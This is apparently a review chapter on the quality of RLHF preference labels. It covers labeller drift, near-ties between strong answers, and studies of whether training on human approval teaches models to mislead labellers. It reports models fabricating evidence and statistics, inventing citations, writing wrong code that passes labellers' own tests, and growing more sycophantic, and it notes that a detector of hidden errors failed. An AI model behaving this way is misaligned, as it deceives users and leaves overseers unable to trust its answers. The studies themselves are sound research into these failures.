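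But longer runs don't prove carelessness, because they also depend on how common each label is. If tweets arrive in random order and a careful labeller gives label $i$ to a share $p_i$ of them, the average run length is about

$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The result is 1.5 if the three labels are equally common, and 1.8 if two labels each account for 47.5% of tweets and the third for the remaining 5%. A change in the mix of tweets could therefore explain most of the increase, even if labellers were just as attentive as before.

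The students' speed doesn't settle the question either. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but the biggest speed-up came between the first two batches, while agreement was still high. The students also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on. The early speed-up seems to have come from practice, and something else must explain the later fall in agreement.

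The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students had labelled a tweet. When all three labelled it within a minute, kappa was 0.98, and when more than a day separated the first label from the last, it was 0.65. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches but more than 20 days by the seventh. The later batches overlapped with coursework deadlines and exam preparation, which may be why the students worked at different times. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy levels and haven't had time to develop different criteria.

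The students may also have discussed their labels. They labelled 901 tweets within a minute of one another, so they must have moved through the list almost in step for long stretches. The software hid their labels from each other but couldn't prevent them from talking. If they did compare notes, the early agreement was artificially high, and part of the decline reflects the end of those conversations rather than worse labelling. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would need gold labels, or the same students' labels on repeated tweets, as well as the agreement rates.

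Accuracy within a session is easier to track when the items have right answers. Mou and colleagues analysed CIFAR-10H, for which 2,571 people each sorted 200 small images into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. Average accuracy was 94.9%. The researchers compared each person's first 100 images with their last 100 and found that accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 18 people. Chance explains few of these cases, because a steady labeller with 95% accuracy would show such a fall less than once in a thousand sessions. But some of the 18 were close to guessing for most of the session, so they may never have been trying.

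Three of these people had quite different accuracy curves. One person's accuracy was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then collapsed. Another's improved at first, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The third person's accuracy dropped to about 15% for a short stretch around the halfway point and then returned to normal. That person still passed nine of the ten attention checks, because with only ten checks among 200 images, a lapse of 20 images may include only one.

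Large declines were rare in a short, easy task, occurring in 0.7% of people. Mou and colleagues were looking for dramatic examples to use in simulations, so their count doesn't measure how common smaller declines were.

### Checking for drift during RLHF

None of these studies involved preference labels. In RLHF, a developer can check for drift with anchor comparisons, whose correct answers stay the same from round to round.

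Stiennon and colleagues used a looser version during OpenAI's work on summaries, because they worried that labellers' criteria might gradually shift as people gained experience and new people joined. Most batches included comparisons between a human-written summary and one from a model trained to imitate such summaries, before any RLHF. The share of comparisons in which labellers preferred one source to the other stayed roughly constant, within noise. The researchers give no figures, and they don't say whether labellers saw the same summaries each time or only summaries from the same sources. They also trained several generations of the imitation model during the project and don't say whether the check always used the same one.

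A constant share is good evidence against a large common shift in taste, such as labellers growing fond of the model's style. It is poor evidence that they stayed careful. In the paper's final evaluation, people preferred the summaries of one large imitation model to the human-written ones 43% of the time. Suppose a share like that is the starting point, and labellers then begin to choose at random on a fifth of pairs:

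$$0.8 \times 43\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 44.4\%$$

The share moves by only 1.4 points, because it was already close to the 50% that random choices produce. OpenAI would have needed almost 10,000 of these comparisons in each batch to distinguish the change from sampling error. Pairs with a clearly better answer make a more sensitive test. If labellers normally choose the better answer 90% of the time, the same carelessness lowers the share to 82%, and about 150 comparisons per batch would be enough to detect the drop.

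The average can also stay constant if some labellers come to favour the model's summaries while others turn against them. It also wouldn't change if labellers became stricter or more lenient about a fault that both kinds of summary contain equally often. OpenAI supervised these labellers closely, and a team without that supervision might drift more.

A developer can check whether an individual labeller's judgements change by giving them some of their own earlier items again without telling them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used this method with two people who labelled examples of antithesis, a figure of speech, in research papers. "Annoying" was one of the possible labels. Each person unknowingly judged 80 items twice, and one gave the same label both times to 61 of them and the other to 67. Between two batches labelled on different days, the second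 person's use of "annoying" rose from 5.6% to 10.0% of the items from one group of papers, but it was flat within each batch. A developer looking only for a gradual trend within each session would miss this change because it happened between sessions. On the repeated items, the second person changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it, which is too few to confirm the rise.

Drift in preference labels is hard to separate from ordinary inconsistency. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found 68% consistency after three days. At that rate, a labeller who repeats 75 comparisons will change about 24 choices even without drift. Drift can be detected from whether those changes favour longer or shorter answers. If 12 go each way, the labeller has no new preference for length. If 18 go towards the longer answer and six towards the shorter, the labeller has probably started to favour length,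 because a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

### Could distress shift everyone's preferences together?

Drift does the most damage when labellers drift in the same direction, because collecting more labels doesn't average it out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained distress could cause this kind of shared drift by leading labellers to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally and put off advice. The distress could come from disturbing prompts in the preference work, or from content moderation that the same people do for the same employer.

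This hypothesis is untested. Most of the evidence that prolonged exposure to disturbing material harms workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that preference labellers changed in this way.

They do show why a shared shift would survive averaging. Let $p_0$ be the usual chance that labellers prefer a given answer, $f$ the fraction of labels that people give while distressed, and $\delta$ the change in their preference when they are. The average preference in the data is then

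$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If distressed people give 20% of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the consoling answer, that answer's share of preferences rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions does not reduce this shift. The 20% and 15-point figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity in RLHF.

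Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200, each person gives one label, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1. By a standard formula for clustered samples, those labels carry as much information as about 48 independent ones. The margin of error on a 50% share is then about 14 points, too wide to detect a 3-point shift. The shift itself would be the same size if everyone worked alone.

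The most direct prediction is that labellers will prefer validating answers more strongly as they see more disturbing material. Testing this requires records of what each person has labelled and when, which companies keep private. A company with those records could include anchor comparisons about grief, loneliness or abuse, and compare the choices of people who have recently handled disturbing material with those of people who haven't. Because the answers would be fixed, any change in preference couldn't be due to the model becoming more consoling. If the two groups started with similar preferences and only the exposed group shifted towards validating answers, that would be the first direct evidence for the hypothesis, although the company would still have to check that both groups had received the same instructions.

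Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose checking the answers of publicly available models for the same consoling style. That would be weaker evidence, because a model can learn to console people from its written guidelines, or from calm labellers who liked kind replies.

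## What happens to labels when the model's answers become hard to tell apart?

Labels can become noisier even if every labeller works as well as before. As the policy improves, labellers often have to choose between two good answers instead of a good one and a bad one. A near-tie is a pair on which labellers report little or no preference.

### The same labeller, closer answers

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller comparing two answers whose scores differ by 2 has an 88% chance of choosing the higher-scored one, assumed here to be the better answer. Two such labellers agree on 79% of pairs ($0.88^2 + 0.12^2$).

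| Score gap | One labeller picks the better answer | Two labellers agree | Votes needed for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 11 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 52% | about 65 |

The labeller is equally careful in every row, but a developer who tracks only agreement could easily think the labeller had become less careful. Agreement would also fall from 79% to 61% if the gap stayed at 2 and each labeller started choosing at random on 39% of pairs.

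The last column assumes that labellers make their mistakes independently, which is risky when answers are close. Suppose labellers favour the longer answer by 0.5 points. If the better answer is shorter, a gap of 2 becomes an effective gap of 1.5, and accuracy falls only from 88% to 82%. A gap of 0.4 becomes −0.1, and accuracy falls from 60% to just under 48%. More votes then make the majority more likely to be wrong. As answers get closer in later rounds, the same bias can therefore decide many more labels than it did in the first.

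A wrong label does less damage when the answers are close in quality. When their scores differ by 2 points, a labeller picks the worse answer in 12% of pairs, for an average loss of 0.24 points per pair. The average loss is 0.27 points at a gap of 1 and 0.16 at a gap of 0.4. Lower accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean worse training data. This holds only if the scores reflect everything that matters, but a persuasive false answer may look just as good to a labeller as a true one.

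### Near-ties in Llama 2's weekly batches

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually detailed record of how labels changed as Meta's chat model improved. The model went through five successive RLHF versions, and preference labels arrived in 14 weekly batches. Labellers wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". The 14 batches contained about 1.4 million comparisons in total, with 5,561 in the first and 249,356 in the last.

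Over the 14 batches, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of strong preferences fell. Touvron and colleagues show this in a chart but don't state the percentages. They think this happened because the models kept improving, which left labellers choosing between two equally good answers.

That is plausible, but the labellers and their task changed too. Meta kept adding labellers, and the existing ones gained practice. Meta also asked for fairly simple prompts at first and more complex ones later. The average text in a comparison, including the earlier conversation, grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the average answer from 159 to 259. Touvron and colleagues link the growth to an effort to collect more conversations with several turns. But the average number of turns was 4.4 in the first batch and 4.3 in the last, so the messages must have become longer.

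The rise is harder to interpret because the lowest rating, "negligibly better/ unsure", covers both labellers who considered the answers equally good and those who had no idea which was better. Harder prompts could make more non-experts unsure even if an expert would see that one answer was clearly better.

Labellers' expectations may also rise as they get used to better answers. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic suspected this when their labellers distinguished less sharply between early models than labellers in a previous test had. The main reason was probably a change in how the models generated answers, but the labellers had also spent most of their time with better models. Meta's labellers could also have become less willing to call an answer "significantly better". Repeating anchor comparisons from the first batch would test this directly.

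Tests of Meta's reward models show that a label contains little information when the two answers are nearly tied. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch and measured how often the model gave the higher score to the answer the labeller had chosen, testing the helpfulness model on helpfulness labels and the safety model on safety labels.

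| Labeller's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All ratings | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Both reward models did little better than chance on near-ties. If the helpfulness model had always scored the better answer higher, its four accuracy figures would correspond to score gaps of roughly 1.4, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The real gaps were probably wider, because the model must have made some mistakes of its own. Touvron and colleagues report that labellers also agreed with each other more often when the answers were clearly different.

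A change in the mix of ratings can lower the overall accuracy even if the accuracy within each category stays the same. If a quarter of the helpfulness labels fall into each of the four categories, the average accuracy is 66%. If the mix shifts to 10% significantly better, 20% better, 30% slightly better and 40% near-ties, the average falls to 62%.

Meta's final evaluation gives some evidence that doesn't depend on changes over time. Three labellers rated each comparison between the finished chat model and a rival. Their agreement, measured with the chance-corrected Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was lower when the two models won about equally often, as with Meta's largest model and ChatGPT, and higher when one model clearly won. Labellers called 31.5% of the comparisons with ChatGPT ties, so the similar win rates weren't simply the result of each model clearly winning half the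 comparisons. Meta used these labels for evaluation rather than training.

### Anthropic's weekly loop

With data from Anthropic's 2022 project, we can compare how predictable the labels were at three stages. The first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons used answers from the starting model. For the next 52,000, Anthropic usually had the model write 16 candidate answers and used a reward model to pick the best. The last 22,000 used answers from RLHF-trained policies, which Anthropic updated roughly weekly over about five weeks.

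The final reward model, trained on data from all three stages, correctly predicted 74% of held-out labels from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Bai and colleagues took this decline as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart.

They found a similar pattern when they tested reward models only on pairs where both answers scored above a threshold. The higher the threshold, the less accurate the reward models were. Bai and colleagues offer three explanations, which may all be true:

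- Telling sophisticated answers apart may require more ability.
- The training data contained few excellent answers to learn from.
- Two excellent answers usually have similar scores, so they are harder to rank than two randomly chosen ones.

Only the third explanation involves the shrinking gap from the worked example, and the threshold causes some of the shrinking. If scores run from 0 to 4 and both answers must score at least 3, the gap can't exceed 1, so accuracy would fall even if Anthropic had collected the whole dataset in a single day. The second explanation could account for some of the fall from 74% to 67%, because the weekly policies supplied less than a fifth of the helpfulness comparisons. More data would help with that, but it wouldn't make two equally good answers easier to rank. The first explanation could apply to labellers as well as to reward models.

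The labellers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expect that their quality probably improved. If so, the labels became harder to predict even though the labellers were better, which strengthens the case that the cause was the answers becoming closer in quality. But Anthropic also discouraged repetition, and Bai and colleagues suspect that experienced labellers may have turned to more esoteric conversations. Unusual topics could make labels less predictable even if the answers were no closer in quality.

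The less predictable labels were still valuable. Anthropic trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and another using about 15,000 from each of the three stages, keeping the total amount of data and the training settings the same. Labellers clearly preferred the policy trained on all three stages.

The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of weekly updates, however, because a third of the second dataset came from the best-of-16 stage. The later labels may also have been better because the labellers had improved, a possibility Bai and colleagues raise. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have needed the same labellers to judge old and new answers in the same weeks.

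### A case where predictability held steady

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta's work on AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Labellers chose the more engaging of two replies, either at the end of an existing conversation or during their own chat with a character. Meta added new labels and retrained its reward model several times between September and December 2024.

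The last of these reward models predicted labels from all four batches about equally well.

| Batch | Existing conversations | Live chats |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 74.2% | 64.4% |
| 18 October | 73.5% | 63.1% |
| 18 November | 75.4% | 64.8% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 66.9% |

In much the same test at Anthropic, accuracy fell from 74% to 67%, but here it didn't fall. Nie and colleagues credit the consistency between batches to changing the labelling guidelines as little as possible. The way Meta generated the replies may also have helped. Some came from a pool of models and others from a model given instructions for rewriting a reply, so the two replies being compared did not necessarily become more alike as the policy improved.

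The comparison may also have started too late to catch a decline. Meta had already developed seven versions before the product's public launch in July 2024. In tests during that period, labellers preferred each new version to the previous one only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. Successive versions were therefore already close overall, although individual replies may not have been near-ties.

The study also shows why a developer shouldn't judge new labels with an old reward model. The November model correctly predicted 61.9% of the December labels on existing conversations, and the December model correctly predicted 74.2% of the same labels. Much of the apparent noise in those labels was a pattern the November model hadn't yet learned.

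Noise in the labels can also hide a reward model's improvement. Nie and colleagues had three labellers judge each pair in a sample from user conversations. They trained a reward model using one randomly chosen label per pair. When they tested it against single labels, training had raised its accuracy only slightly, from 59.0% to 60.2%. When they tested it only on pairs where all three labellers had agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. Training only on unanimous pairs did no better, reaching 70.9% on the same test.

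Noisy labels therefore harmed the test more than the training. Nie and colleagues caution that their labellers judged engagement, which is subjective, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

Testing only on unanimous pairs gives a developer a clearer result, but it biases the test towards easy comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, three labellers all agree on 69% of pairs with a gap of 2 but on only 28% of pairs with a gap of 0.4. When they agree on the closer pairs, all three have chosen the worse answer 23% of the time.

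### Discarding the near-ties

The simplest response is to train only on stronger preferences. Bai and colleagues did this in Anthropic's project. For Llama 3, Meta kept only pairs where the labeller had called the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better".

Discarding near-ties can remove much of a dataset. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 673 preferences left after removing low-quality labels and ties. It then kept only the 291 where the participant called one answer "much better", which removed another 57%. In RLHF, the loss grows as the model's answers become more alike. If near-ties rise from 20% to 50% of the labels, a developer who discards them has to collect 60% more comparisons to end up with the same number of usable ones.

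Discarding near-ties also removes useful information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if $n$ labellers judge the same pair and each picks the better answer with probability $p$, the standard error of the estimated score gap is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, 100 labels on a pair of answers estimate the gap between their scores with a standard error of 0.31 points when the gap is 2 and 0.20 when it is 0.4. Labels on a close pair are therefore weak evidence about which answer is better, but good evidence that the difference is small. Without labels on close pairs, a reward model may exaggerate small differences, and training will then optimize the policy for them. This may be one reason Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels still improved their reward model.

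Filtering can also hide the problem from the developer. If near-ties become more common but the developer calculates agreement only on the labels that remain, agreement may look steady from round to round. Recording the share of labels discarded from each batch would reveal the change.

Meta tried a gentler approach with Llama 2, keeping the near-ties but asking less of the reward model on them. It changed the loss for each label to

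$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,a_c) - r(x,a_r) - m\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $a_c$ is the chosen answer, $a_r$ is the rejected one and $m$ is a margin that depends on the labeller's rating. In one version, $m$ was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for near-ties. The reward model therefore had to separate the scores widely only when the labeller saw a large difference.

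The margin raised overall accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0%, and accuracy on near-ties from 54.5% to 55.0%. Tripling the margin slightly improved accuracy on the clearest pairs but lowered it to 54.3% on near-ties. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less once there was more data.

### Asking harder questions

If a model answers easy prompts well every time, a developer can give it prompts that it still sometimes gets wrong. Meta did this for Llama 2 by gradually moving labellers towards more complex prompts. Touvron and colleagues had their models answer prompts from each batch and scored the answers with a reward model. Scores fell from batch to batch, which suggests that the later prompts were harder. Meta again made the prompts more complex as Llama 3 improved, targeting areas where it was still weak.

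Harder prompts don't necessarily make answers easier to compare. If the model fails completely, the labeller has to choose between two bad answers. Near-ties became more common in Llama 2's data even as the prompts got harder, so the harder prompts evidently didn't offset whatever was causing the increase.

A developer needs prompts to which the model gives some good answers and some bad ones. To find such prompts for training the policy, Nie and colleagues generated several answers to each prompt, scored them with the reward model, and favoured the prompts whose scores varied most. Selecting the prompts with the lowest average scores had worked badly because long conversations tended to score lower whatever their difficulty. As a result, romantic and other role-play prompts appeared four times as often as they should have. A developer could use the same measure of variation to choose prompts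 for labellers, but it would miss any difference that the reward model couldn't detect.

Answers to harder prompts also take longer to judge and may require knowledge that non-experts don't have. Even if these answers differ more in quality, a non-expert may have to guess which is better, and the developer may have to pay for an expert.

Changing the prompts makes rounds harder to compare, too. Keeping a fixed share of ordinary prompts in every batch would help, and also keep the data closer to what users ask.

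### Comparing answers from different models

Developers can also make the two answers differ more by taking them from different models. Meta did this for Llama 2 and Llama 3. With Llama 2, it also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic often used several RLHF-trained policies at once, hoping to get more varied answers, since RLHF tends to make a single policy's answers more alike.

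Taking the second answer from a weaker model helps by widening the typical gap in scores. Suppose the scores of one policy's answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5. The root-mean-square gap between two of them is then about 0.7 ($\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}$). If the second answer comes from an equally variable model that scores one point lower on average, the gap rises to about 1.2 ($\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2+1^2}$).

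Many of these clearer labels will only confirm that one model is better than the other, which is useful for checking progress. Touvron and colleagues included the previous version when collecting new labels partly because this also let them check whether the latest version had got worse. But improving the current policy also requires comparisons between its own better and worse answers, and an answer from a weaker model may contain faults that the current policy no longer has.

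Different models also have different styles, and a reward model can learn to favour the style of the model that usually wins. Nie and colleagues guarded against this by filtering their pairs for differences in length and number of emojis. This filtering makes it harder for the reward model to rely on these features, but it removes some of the variety that comes from sampling several models.

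## Does training on human approval make errors harder for labellers to catch?

Training on preference labels makes a policy less likely to give answers that labellers reject, so a growing share of its remaining errors are ones that labellers miss. Suppose that out of 100 answers from a policy, 50 are right, 30 contain an obvious error, and 20 contain an error that labellers overlook. If the policy stops giving obviously wrong answers and keeps the rest in the same proportions, 71% of its answers will be right, but labellers who used to catch 60% of its errors will now catch none.

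A policy that can't find more right answers may instead learn to make errors that labellers miss. If it replaces the 30 obvious errors with 30 hidden ones, approval rises from 70% to 100% while accuracy stays at 50%. To the developer, this looks like a large improvement. Which of these outcomes is closer to real RLHF depends on whether it is easier for the policy to become right or to become convincing.

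Random carelessness by labellers doesn't create this pressure, because a policy can't learn to trigger it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the automated checkers that developers use in training, finds that random checker errors mostly slow learning, while errors the policy can learn to trigger make learning stall or collapse. A policy could learn to mislead labellers by inventing citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that labellers can distinguish an answer that looks sourced from one that is sourced only by checking. Anthropic's labellers often preferred answers with dead links, evidently without checking them.

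### The first direct test

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF, using two tasks with known right answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average. Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters.

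The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one that imitated people's earlier judgements of arguments about the same kind of question and one that learned from preference labels on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, close to the correlation between different people's judgements (0.63).

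Thirty-five labellers from Upwork then judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They didn't know which model had produced an answer. They said how confident they were that each answer was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval. The table gives the results for a sample of 250 questions per task. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that labellers approved, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

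| Task and reward | Change in approval | Labellers' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. In programming, the labellers' approval rate and error rate rose by almost the same amount. Approving a correct program lowers the error rate and approving an incorrect one raises it, so if accuracy stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals went to incorrect programs.

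Carelessness doesn't explain the increase. Labellers on the reading task earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes both before and after training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The increase wasn't limited to a few gullible people either, since between 71% and 90% of labellers made more errors after training, depending on the reward used in training.

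Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers and the full set of tests. Accuracy then improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### How the trained models misled people

On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training on human approval. Before this training, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterward, it argued more consistently, picked quotations that seemed to support its answer, and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect. In one case it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, and the labeller gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

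The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed the labellers' own tests. One passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests but every test the labeller wrote. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the labeller's first test, so the worse program looked better. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Labellers who couldn't follow the code had to rely on testing it, and the model had learned from its reward to pass their tests. The trained model made fewer of the mistakes that labellers looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

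Wen and colleagues tried to find hidden errors with a detector that examines the model's internal activity instead of its answers. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on their own model it did little better than guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* treats a failure of this kind as a sign that the detector doesn't transfer between tasks. A detector built for the new task might still work.

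### A serious flaw in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded, not on whether it was true. The policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage during training. According to GPT-4o, some 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

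A policy in that position can raise its reward only by becoming more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the policy ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. With two options, that gives an accuracy of around 50%.

They then gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, which contained the information needed to answer correctly. To fit the passage in, they switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and they also had the model reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

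The new result doesn't fully explain the old one. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text, but when they hid the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling. Another change, to either the model or the prompts, must have prevented the fall. They counted a policy as exploiting the reward model only if its accuracy fell while its reward rose, so by their definition the policy was no longer exploiting it. That definition is narrower than Wen and colleagues' claim, because a policy can also mislead people by becoming more convincing while its accuracy stays the same.

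Chandna and colleagues showed that a policy can improve under this kind of reward, but they didn't ask any labellers to judge the new answers. A policy with 72% accuracy still gets 28% of questions wrong, and those errors could be easier or harder to catch than the original model's.

The programming experiment has milder faults. Its code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. They didn't rerun the experiment, so it is the stronger half of the original evidence, but its reward came from two fixed tests rather than human labels.

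Wen and colleagues replied in the same article that they hid the passage on purpose, to imitate labellers who don't have time to check a long text, and that they never instructed or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive people. They add that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, although the largest developers may be able to avoid it. The point about time is reasonable, but a reward model without the passage can't look up even one quotation, as a hurried labeller could. In earlier experiments where judges couldn't read the passage, a tool showed them which quotations were genuine. The reply also fits poorly with the original paper, which called its method a standard RLHF pipeline and didn't mention hiding the passage.

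The reading experiment is therefore best understood as a test of what happens when neither the policy nor the source of the reward can find the right answer. Non-experts judging a specialised question may be nearly as uninformed as that reward model, but the policy may know more than they do. If it does, and if right answers are usually easier to argue for, training on the non-experts' labels could still make the policy more accurate.

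### From one training run to many rounds

Neither study included a full RLHF loop. Wen and colleagues trained each model once against a fixed reward and did not use the judgements they collected afterwards for further training. In a second round, labellers who had learned to recognise fabricated statistics could start rejecting them. But they would still have to notice the fabrications, and labellers in the reading experiment approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

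Their labellers also weren't typical non-experts. The reading task required no specialised knowledge, but the researchers hired 45 people and dropped ten after practice, including some who agreed with the model blindly. The programmers were computing students with experience in Python. Less selected labellers would probably miss more errors from the start, which would leave less room for their false positive rate to rise. Time may have mattered as much as skill. Reading a whole passage in three minutes would require a speed of well over 1,000 words a minute, so the labellers had to search for evidence.

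The labellers also judged one answer at a time, whereas labellers in RLHF usually compare answers. A second answer can expose an error by contradicting the first, but not if both contain the same error.

Errors may also become harder to catch because models get better. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test of an automated checker that judged answers without a reference solution. As the model writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the checker rejected fell from 68% to 17%, even though nobody had trained the model to fool it. If people have the same difficulty, some of the rise in missed errors over many rounds would happen even with a perfect reward. To isolate the effect of training on approval, a developer would need to compare models of similar accuracy. Wen and colleagues could do this because their models barely improved.

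People miss many errors even when training on human approval hasn't made them harder to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had replaced with wrong ones. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. The experts weren't labelling preferences, and non-experts might do worse because they would know less about good teaching.

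If labellers catch large errors more often than small ones, training on their judgements should leave mostly small errors, which usually do less harm. The danger is that it may also leave serious errors that are hard to see, such as a wrong drug dose in an otherwise careful answer.

### Tone and length

Training can exploit labellers' habits only if those habits are consistent. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers for being assertive, long or in agreement with the user. They also cite a policy that was trained on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and learned to write longer answers of lower quality.

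A policy can always make its answers sound more certain without making them more accurate. An assertive tone probably has the most influence on people who can't check the content. A chemist can reject a confident mistake about chemistry, but someone who doesn't know the subject may take the confidence as evidence that the answer is correct.

Longer answers can hide errors as well as appeal to labellers. Suppose a labeller has time to check three claims, chosen at random, and one claim in the answer is false. The chance that the labeller checks the false claim is 60% if the answer has five claims and 25% if it has 12. A policy that pads its answers therefore gets more errors past labellers, even if they don't prefer long answers, unless the labellers get more time or help with checking individual claims.

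### How a small preference for agreement grows

The best-developed theory concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), who cite this finding in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training turns such a preference into a more sycophantic policy.

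They start from the policy that would best satisfy the usual RLHF objective. With $\pi_0$ as the starting model and $\eta$ as the price of moving away from it, that policy gives answer $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto \pi_0(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\eta}$$

Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. Sycophancy on a prompt rises if and only if this factor is larger, on average, for answers that agree with the false belief than for answers that correct it.

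For example, suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 points higher than every correction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap means labellers prefer the agreeing answer in only 62% of comparisons. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5/\eta}$. With $\eta = 1$, the trained policy agrees 41% of the time. With the same labels and $\eta = 0.25$, which lets the policy move further from the starting model, it agrees 76% of the time. If the starting model almost never agrees with the belief, the same increase in odds still leaves agreement uncommon.

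It isn't enough, however, for labellers to favour agreement in most comparisons. Under light training, what matters is the average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction. Suppose labellers choose agreement 60% of the time against nine corrections out of ten, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally clear. The average log-odds are

$$\frac{9 \times \ln(0.6/0.4) + \ln(0.01/0.99)}{10} \approx -0.09$$

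The negative result means that light training makes the policy slightly less sycophantic, even though labellers chose agreement 54% of the time overall. This is possible because a few very persuasive corrections can outweigh a widespread mild preference for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common, and having more answers to choose from increased it further. The same procedure reduced sycophancy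 on prompts where corrections scored higher.

These results support the theory about the direction of change, but they don't measure labellers' bias directly. A reward model may score a false answer highly because it lacks the relevant facts, even if its labellers knew them. The theory also assumes unlimited labels and perfect training.

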